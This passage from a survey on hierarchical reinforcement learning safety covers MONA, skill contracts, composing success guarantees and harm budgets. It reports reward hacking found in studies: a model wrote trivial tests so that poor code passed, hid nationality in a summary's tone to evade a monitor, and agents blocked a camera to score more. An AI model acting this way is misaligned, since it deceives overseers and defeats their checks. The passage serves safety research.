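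Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, apply preferences to language-model agents at three levels: whole runs, subtasks and single steps. GPT-4o divides an expert's run into subtasks, such as fetching an apple from the fridge. The agent makes its own attempt at each subtask, with the same starting point and length, and training favours the expert's version. Training at all three levels beat earlier methods on three benchmarks. Gao and colleagues estimate the value of each attempt by having a fixed model finish the task several times and averaging the results, so these preferences also rest on outcomes. *GoalLadder* (2025) instead uses a vision-language model as the judge, comparing images against a written instruction to find states closer to the goal.

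Another approach is to ask people for written rules at both levels before training begins. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o turn such rules into two rewards, one for choosing subtasks and one for carrying them out. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them, and stay away from a stool whenever it was fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward, based only on the current state and action, can't express the alternation if the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last. The ordinary rewards that GPT-4o wrote also penalised going near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down an egg, so the robot didn't learn to avoid the stool on the way.

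Among the agents that completed the kitchen task, 62.5% of those with two rewards followed the rules perfectly, compared with none of those with one reward. Thirty people also watched videos from two other tasks and rated how well the agents followed the rules. In a rescue task, agents with two rewards scored 4.64 out of 5 overall, and those with one scored 3.46. The gap came mainly from the rule to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another, since both groups of agents got similar ratings for avoiding hazards. The researchers had supplied the list of subtasks, so every rule could refer to them by name. Qian and colleagues leave combining this approach with learned skills to future work.

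### Do learned skills meet the assumptions?

Yan and Lipton's guarantee assumes that every subgoal is reachable, that designers already have a good goal function, and that people judge short stretches of behavior accurately. Learned skills can break all three assumptions.

A subgoal counts as reachable only if some skill is certain to reach it in the time allowed. Such certainty is plausible for adding an argument to an essay, but less so for a robot whose wheels slip. Without subgoal testing, HAC's manager often chose subgoals that were out of range. The algorithm plans as if every subgoal will be reached, so an unreachable one can look attractive for a long time.

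Yan and Lipton say that the finished agent is only as good as its goal function. The agent can learn which of several candidate goal functions works best, but somebody still has to supply the candidates. People know how to outline an essay because they've written many, but they have no such experience with subgoals that an agent invents for itself. If the agent's encoder changes, the same choice of subgoal may also come to stand for a different place.

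An advantage of the goal function is that it specifies a complete state. If that state includes the fire exit, a robot that brings the trolley to the dock but blocks the exit hasn't reached the subgoal and doesn't get the bonus. In practice, though, subgoals usually specify only part of the state. If the subgoal were just "trolley at the dock", the robot would get all 1,800 points even with the exit blocked. Decoding a learned subgoal into a picture helps people check it only if the picture shows the important details.

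The assumption about accurate judgement is most plausible for opaque skills, because people judge the behaviour and don't have to understand the network. Somebody who watches all 30 steps can see a skill drag crates in front of the exit and pull them away again, which an option model wouldn't show. But somebody who watches only one skill can't see harm that builds up across several. Suppose each of ten skills pushes the crates 20 centimetres towards an exit two metres away. Each push looks harmless, and a person who watches the last one may give it the same rating as the others.

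Wrong ratings matter more as the agent gets better at planning. Yan and Lipton's manager looks for the sequence of 30 skills with the highest total rating. That is also the best sequence if the ratings are accurate, but if people overrate certain combinations of skills, the manager will learn to choose them.

### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method for agents whose judges can be fooled in this way. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent also counts the reward it expects later, but a MONA agent maximises only

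r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an agent can take an action now that will fool its judge ten steps later. Ordinary training strengthens that action because the later reward counts towards it. MONA excludes the later reward, so training strengthens the action only if the overseer already thinks it looks useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

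The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

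In another setting, the same model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy but made no difference to the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

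The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed it through tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The last setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01, but the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, which earns 0.92 if it takes 8 steps. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes in 20 steps earns 1.80. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original project, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. With MONA they never did, and 99.9% of runs went as intended.

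### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision was used as the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone again, because this led the frozen model to the right answer.

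When people give current feedback on plans, running each plan with the present skills and showing them the result can help them keep up as those skills change. But a manager can then earn approval for a plan whose result fools the judge, even if nobody would have approved the plan in advance. Idealised feedback avoids this because people judge the plan before anyone runs it, though it needs more data. The outcome-based preferences in DIPPER and in Gao and colleagues' method also lack MONA's protection.

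Overseers can't approve every action in a long training run, so a network would probably have to learn to predict their approval. Heath tried this in the camera grid. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Agents that have barely learned the task may not have had time to learn to block the camera, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

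MONA can also make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, a strong move that baffled expert players at first. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

### When a step is a whole skill

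MONA prevents only hacks that need more than one step, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending whenever the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. By that definition, a skill that runs for 30 time steps consists of 30 steps. Having people approve each one would give the most protection, but they would have to judge every small movement, and the skill could learn only movements whose purpose they understood.

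Their practical advice is to make each step as large as people can judge accurately, but small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. By this standard, a skill that carries a box across a room could count as one step, but a skill that empties a bank account probably couldn't, even if it took only three actions.

MONA also has a version with a longer horizon, in which the agent adds up its immediate rewards over M further steps and then receives the overseer's approval of the state it has reached. If that horizon ends when the skill ends, the result is a subtask in Sutton and colleagues' sense, with the immediate reward as c and the approval as z. A reward-respecting subtask has almost the same form, but its z includes a value that the agent learned from later rewards. A skill that blocks the camera would score well by that value, because the next skill can then push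 in both boxes. If people supplied z by forecasting how useful the stopping state would be, the first skill would gain nothing from the next skill pushing in both boxes.

Hacks within a skill would remain possible. In the grid, longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, though they also tended to improve performance. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes became a single skill, the agent could carry out the whole hack in one step.

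The manager needs the same treatment. If it plans for the highest total reward over all 30 skills, it can combine skills that each look fine into a trick. Under MONA, it would choose each subgoal only for its immediate reward and approval, and the long-term planning would have to come from the overseer's forecasts. This is practical only if the overseer understands what each subgoal will lead to, which can't be predicted from a label such as "skill 17".

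The overseer could first test skill 17 by itself from many starting points and base the approval on where the skill stopped and what it did on the way. The approval would then depend on outcomes, but only those within one skill. The manager would still gain nothing by preparing a trick for a later skill to complete, as long as skill 17 behaved in the real plan as it had in the tests.

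## Guarantees for single skills and for their combination

People who test a skill by itself need to know which results would make it acceptable in a plan with other skills. Klissarov and colleagues call subtasks modular if an agent can reuse their solutions without concern for exactly how they work. Reusing a skill this way is wise only if someone has written down what the rest of the plan can assume about it and has checked that those assumptions hold.

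### What a skill contract contains

Engineers call such a statement a contract. In the definition that *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies to language-model agents, a contract pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees about its behaviour when those assumptions hold. A contract for skill 17 might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Skill 17 |
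|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Robot holds the trolley, fire exit is clear |
| Permitted end states | Trolley at the dock, robot at rest |
| Time limit | 60 steps |
| Minimum probability of success | 0.99 from every permitted start |
| Limits on the way | Fire exit stays clear at every step |

A skill that pushes crates against the exit breaks only the last line. A skill that blocks the exit and clears it again before stopping also breaks only that line, but an option model wouldn't reveal the temporary blockage.

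The contract needs a separate limit on how often the skill may block the exit. If designers dropped the last line and counted any run that blocks the exit as a failure, a skill that always reaches the dock but blocks the exit in 1% of runs would still meet the contract. That may be far too often for a fire exit.

Two skills fit together if every permitted end state of the first is a permitted start state for the second. The subgoal bonus in Yan and Lipton's method trains skills to fit together, whereas a contract lets people check that they do.

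### Dividing up a requirement

If 20 skills run in a row and each succeeds with probability 0.99, they all succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the whole plan to succeed 95% of the time, each skill must succeed with probability of about 0.9974, or about one failure in 390 runs.

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated this division. People supply the starting conditions, end states and time limit of every skill, and a required probability for the whole task. The method draws a map in which each skill is an arrow from one set of states to another. A skill either follows its arrow, with probability p, or fails and ends the run. The method then works in a loop:

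1. It finds the smallest set of probabilities, by their sum, that would let some route meet the overall requirement.
2. It trains the skill that is furthest below its required probability.
3. It runs that skill 300 times to estimate its success rate.
4. If the skill has used up its training allowance, the method treats the estimate as the best the skill can do, and divides up the requirement again.

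Neary and colleagues prove that if each skill succeeds with at least its own probability p from every permitted start, the real agent succeeds at least as often as the map predicts. Wherever one skill ends successfully, the next can start and succeeds with at least its own p, so the probability of completing the route is at least the product of the skills' p values.

The condition about every start is essential. Suppose a door-opening skill works from 99 of 100 starting places. It scores 0.99 when testers choose the places at random, but the plan always fails if the previous skill always stops at the one place where door-opening fails.

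*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) examines the same multiplication for language-model agents that hand work to one another. The multiplication is valid only if, given a proper handoff, the first agent's success makes no difference to the second agent's chances. The paper reports that this assumption does not fully hold in practice. Adding the failure rates instead gives a weaker guarantee but avoids the assumption. If each of 20 skills fails in at most 1% of the plan's runs, at most 20% of runs include a failure, so the plan succeeds at least 80% of the time. But the 1% has to be the failure rate within the plan, which may differ from the rate in separate tests.

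### The labyrinth experiments

In the main experiment, an agent with 12 skills had to cross a labyrinth of rooms, some with lava, with a probability of at least 0.95. Each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, and touching lava ended the run. The shortest route used four skills and passed the lava. After 600,000 training steps, the method required a success probability of 0.97 from two of these skills and about 1 from the other two. One of the skills that needed 0.97 had to cross a lava room, and it reached only 0.88 by the end of its allotted training. That route could no longer reach 0.95, even if the other three skills always succeeded. The method switched to a route without lava that used five other skills, required 0.99 from each, and trained them until the whole plan met its target. It never trained the skills that neither route needed.

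A single agent without separate skills took about 30 million steps to learn the task, compared with fewer than two million for this method. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because the single agent didn't have the starting conditions and end states.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the work, repeats the experiment with an agent that sees only images of its surroundings. The lava skill now reached a success probability of 0.94, but the predicted success of the whole route was 0.91, four percentage points below the requirement, so the method changed course again.

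In another version, the agent rolled a ball through a simulated labyrinth. Each skill earned 1 for reaching its exit, but at every step it lost reward in proportion to the ball's distance from the exit. A skill could have lost less by rolling the ball into the lava, which ended the run, so the researchers added a penalty for that. Without the penalty, the contract would probably have exposed the problem, because the success rate depends on where the ball ends up, not on the skill's reward.

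### How many tests it takes

An estimate from 300 runs is rough, as Neary and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, could give it a margin of error. But even if all 300 runs succeed, the formula shows only that the true success rate is at least 0.93, with 95% confidence, which is too low for a requirement of 0.97. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing policies whose workings nobody can inspect, uses an exact calculation called the Clopper-Pearson interval, which would raise that lower bound to 0.99. A common approximation based on the bell curve would wrongly put the margin of error at zero. The exact calculation requires runs that are independent and drawn in the same way, so testers have to reset the simulator before each run. It also bounds the average success rate over the starts that testers sampled, while the proof needs a bound for the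 worst start.

Certifying skills one by one can take many test runs. In the 20-skill plan, each skill needs a success rate of 0.9974. To be 95% confident about all 20, testers would need about 2,340 runs of each skill without a single failure, or nearly 47,000 runs in total. If they tested the whole plan instead, 59 runs without a failure would support the same claim that the plan's success rate is at least 0.95.

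Testing skills separately is useful when the skills appear in many plans. In the last experiment of the 2023 paper, the researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the agent already had every skill it needed. Before the agent took a step in that labyrinth, the method predicted that the new combination of skills would meet the requirement.

### A limit on total harm

The task of reaching a place can be divided among skills, and so can a ban. If no skill ever enters the lava, no sequence of those skills does. A limit on a total is different because skills that each stay within the limit can exceed it together.

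Suppose a robot that carries open tubs of paint may spill at most 100 ml per trip. If each of the 20 skills it uses may spill 10 ml, every skill can stay within its limit while the trip spills 200 ml. Limiting each skill to 5 ml would keep the total within 100 ml, but would rule out a ramp that the robot can't climb without spilling 30 ml, even if the other 19 skills spill almost nothing. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) describes the general difficulty that a shared budget creates by linking subproblems a planner could otherwise solve separately.

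The remedy is to pass on what remains. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, built a planner called COBeTS that gives the next skill a budget of

(total budget − discounted cost so far) / γ^t

where t is the number of steps taken. If every skill keeps within the budget it receives, the whole plan keeps within the total. In one test, a robot on a line was unsure of its position and had to find its bearings near a light before going to its goal, without straying into a forbidden region beyond the light. COBeTS earned 68.6 on average, with a cost of 0.027 against a limit of 0.1. Two planners without skills also respected the limit, but earned 5.9 and −9.2. The researchers wrote the robot's skills by hand, and they name this as a significant limitation.

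Skills that each keep within a budget for average cost can still exceed it when combined. Suppose the paint robot may spill 100 ml on average, and its first skill spills either nothing or 200 ml, with equal probability. That skill keeps within the budget on average. If it spills nothing, the next skill may spill 100 ml, and if it spills 200 ml, the next must spill nothing. The trip can therefore spill 100 ml or 200 ml with equal probability, an average of 150 ml. Jamgochian and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem because it counts a skill's expected cost together with the cost of everything the agent does afterwards. A stricter contract, under which no skill ever spills more than the remaining budget, would also avoid it.

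Even a correct average can hide rare, large failures. A robot that spills nothing on 99 trips and 10 litres on the hundredth averages 100 ml per trip. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead limits the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Newer planners also learn how to divide a budget. The one in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) first picks a subgoal, then decides how much of the remaining budget to allocate to it.

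### Harmless skills that do harm together

Suppose one skill parks a trolley against the left wall of a corridor and another skill parks a second trolley against the right wall. Either trolley alone leaves room to pass, but together they block the corridor.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. In the smallest example, two capabilities together produce a third, which is forbidden. An agent with only one of the two is safe, but a pair of agents that has both between them is unsafe. Spera notes that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and describes the paper's contribution as formalising them for AI agents. Spera works for a company and has filed a provisional patent on the method.

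*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous pairs among 1,520 skills that language-model agents can download from a public registry. For example, one skill might read private files and another might send data over the network. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 passed a check on their own, which gives 211,575 pairs. An automatic scan flagged 22% of these pairs, but a human audit of a sample suggested that only about 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks.

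Whether harm followed depended on the model. When researchers explicitly asked the agent to download something and then run it, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The study is therefore good evidence that checks on single skills miss risky combinations, but not good evidence that the combinations made these models misbehave.

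A simple way to keep the corridor passable is to put the limit on the state of the world instead of on each skill's own contribution. The contract would then require that if the corridor is passable when a skill starts, it stays passable until the skill stops. If every skill meets this contract, no sequence can block the corridor, because each skill starts with the passable corridor that the last one left. The second trolley skill fails the contract in any test that starts with a trolley on the left. It had looked harmless because nobody had tested it from that starting state. The same method works for total harm if the state includes the amount of paint spilled so far.

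*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses this argument for agents that call software tools. The agent must submit a mathematical proof with each request, and the tool runs only if a checker accepts the proof. Each operation starts with the system in a state that complies with the contract and leaves it in a compliant state, so the contract holds whatever requests the agent makes, as long as the paper's assumptions about the system are true.

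### Safe Option-Critic

Contracts are checked against finished skills, but designers can also try to make skills safer while they learn. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, changed what option-critic maximises to

expected return − ψ × expected value of δ²

where δ is the agent's prediction error, the gap between the value it expected from an action and what it then observed. The penalty applies to the first state and option of an episode, and ψ sets its weight.

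They tested this in a grid of four rooms with a slippery patch. Steps on the patch gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages zero, like the reward for ordinary steps. Ordinary option-critic took the shortest route, across the patch. With ψ at 0.05, the agent went round it, and its returns varied less. In three Atari games, a moderate penalty raised the average score, but a larger one could ruin it:

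| ψ | *Ms. Pacman* | *Amidar* | *Q\*bert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

Scores also varied a great deal from game to game, so the gain in *Q\*bert*, for instance, is small next to the spread.

Safe Option-Critic treats a skill as safe if its results are predictable. Once the agent has learned that crossing wet concrete brings a penalty of exactly 1 per step, a skill that crosses it produces no prediction error. If the reward ignores the concrete, crossing it never produces a prediction error. The method may therefore steer an agent away from gambles, but it can't replace a limit on harm.

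### Fixing what a subgoal means

A contract also needs end states whose meaning stays put. One way to get them is to write the task in a formal logic. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, use a language called SpectRL, a fragment of temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about what happens over time. A task for the warehouse robot might read:

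achieve (trolley at dock) ensuring (exit clear); achieve (robot at base)

The semicolon means "and then", and the language also has an "or". Each phrase in brackets is a true-or-false test that a program applies to the state. The meaning of "exit clear" stays fixed unless someone edits the test, whereas a learned encoder can change during training. Software turns the whole formula into a map much like Neary and colleagues', where each arrow is a subtask of reaching one set of states while staying inside another.

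Reward machines serve a similar purpose. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, and the reward depends on both the current stage and the state. In the kitchen task where a robot had to alternate between apples and eggs, two stages, "apple next" and "egg next", would be enough to express the rule. Neary and colleagues point out that such stages are specific to one task, whereas the sets of states on their own map can be used in many.

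People often write these formulas too loosely. In Ambadkar and colleagues' example, an agent has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but the region includes a trap that it can't leave. Their method, AutoSpec, finds the part of the formula where training fails and tries to repair it, for instance by cutting the trap out of the region, adding a waypoint or finding another route. They prove that any behaviour that satisfies the repaired formula also satisfies the original, so the repair can narrow what "middle region" means but can't replace the task with an easier one. It also can't add a requirement that the original left out, such as one about the fire exit.

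### Skills without named states

These guarantees depend on states that people can name and effects that they can measure. Ambadkar and colleagues say that accurate tests for phrases like "exit clear" are one of the main difficulties of the approach. The problem is worse for opaque skills. If an agent invents a skill for its own subgoal, nobody has stated where the skill may start or what it should achieve, so there is nothing to check it against.

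People can write a contract for a skill known only by a number, such as skill 17, partly because the contract describes places in the world that have names, such as the dock and the exit, rather than the skill's network. After testing the skill by itself, they can use the starts from which it behaved acceptably as its starting conditions, and the places where it then stopped as its permitted end states. The resulting contract covers what the skill does, and people can write it without learning why the planner chooses the skill. If the skill is still learning, the contract is only as reliable as the latest round of tests.

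This works for a short list of skills, but Director's manager can set about 16.8 million subgoals, and testing each one 300 times would take about five billion runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee that needs fewer runs. It treats tasks as random draws, runs the policy on a sample of them, and bounds the chance that the policy falls below a chosen standard on a new task. The bound holds however the policy was trained. Testers could treat subgoals as the tasks and sample those that the manager actually sets. The guarantee would then cover most subgoals instead of all, and it would no longer hold once the manager began to choose subgoals differently, as it would if it learned to favour a harmful shortcut.

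People can also enforce limits from outside the agent. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three strengths of enforcement in software built on language models. A program may state a rule in the prompt without checking it, check each answer and reject violations, or withhold the ability to break the rule. To limit refunds, for example, developers could write an instruction, add a program that refuses large payments, or give the agent no refund tool. *Agent Contracts* (2026) ends a run when the agent exceeds its budget, but software can count a model's text only after the model has generated it, so the agent may exceed the budget before it is stopped. Stopping a robot may itself be dangerous, as on the tram line.

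A fixed barrier around the fire exit avoids both problems. It needs no tests of individual skills, and it would stop even skills the agent hasn't invented yet from pushing crates against the door. However, it protects only the exit, and people have to be able to get through the barrier in a fire.
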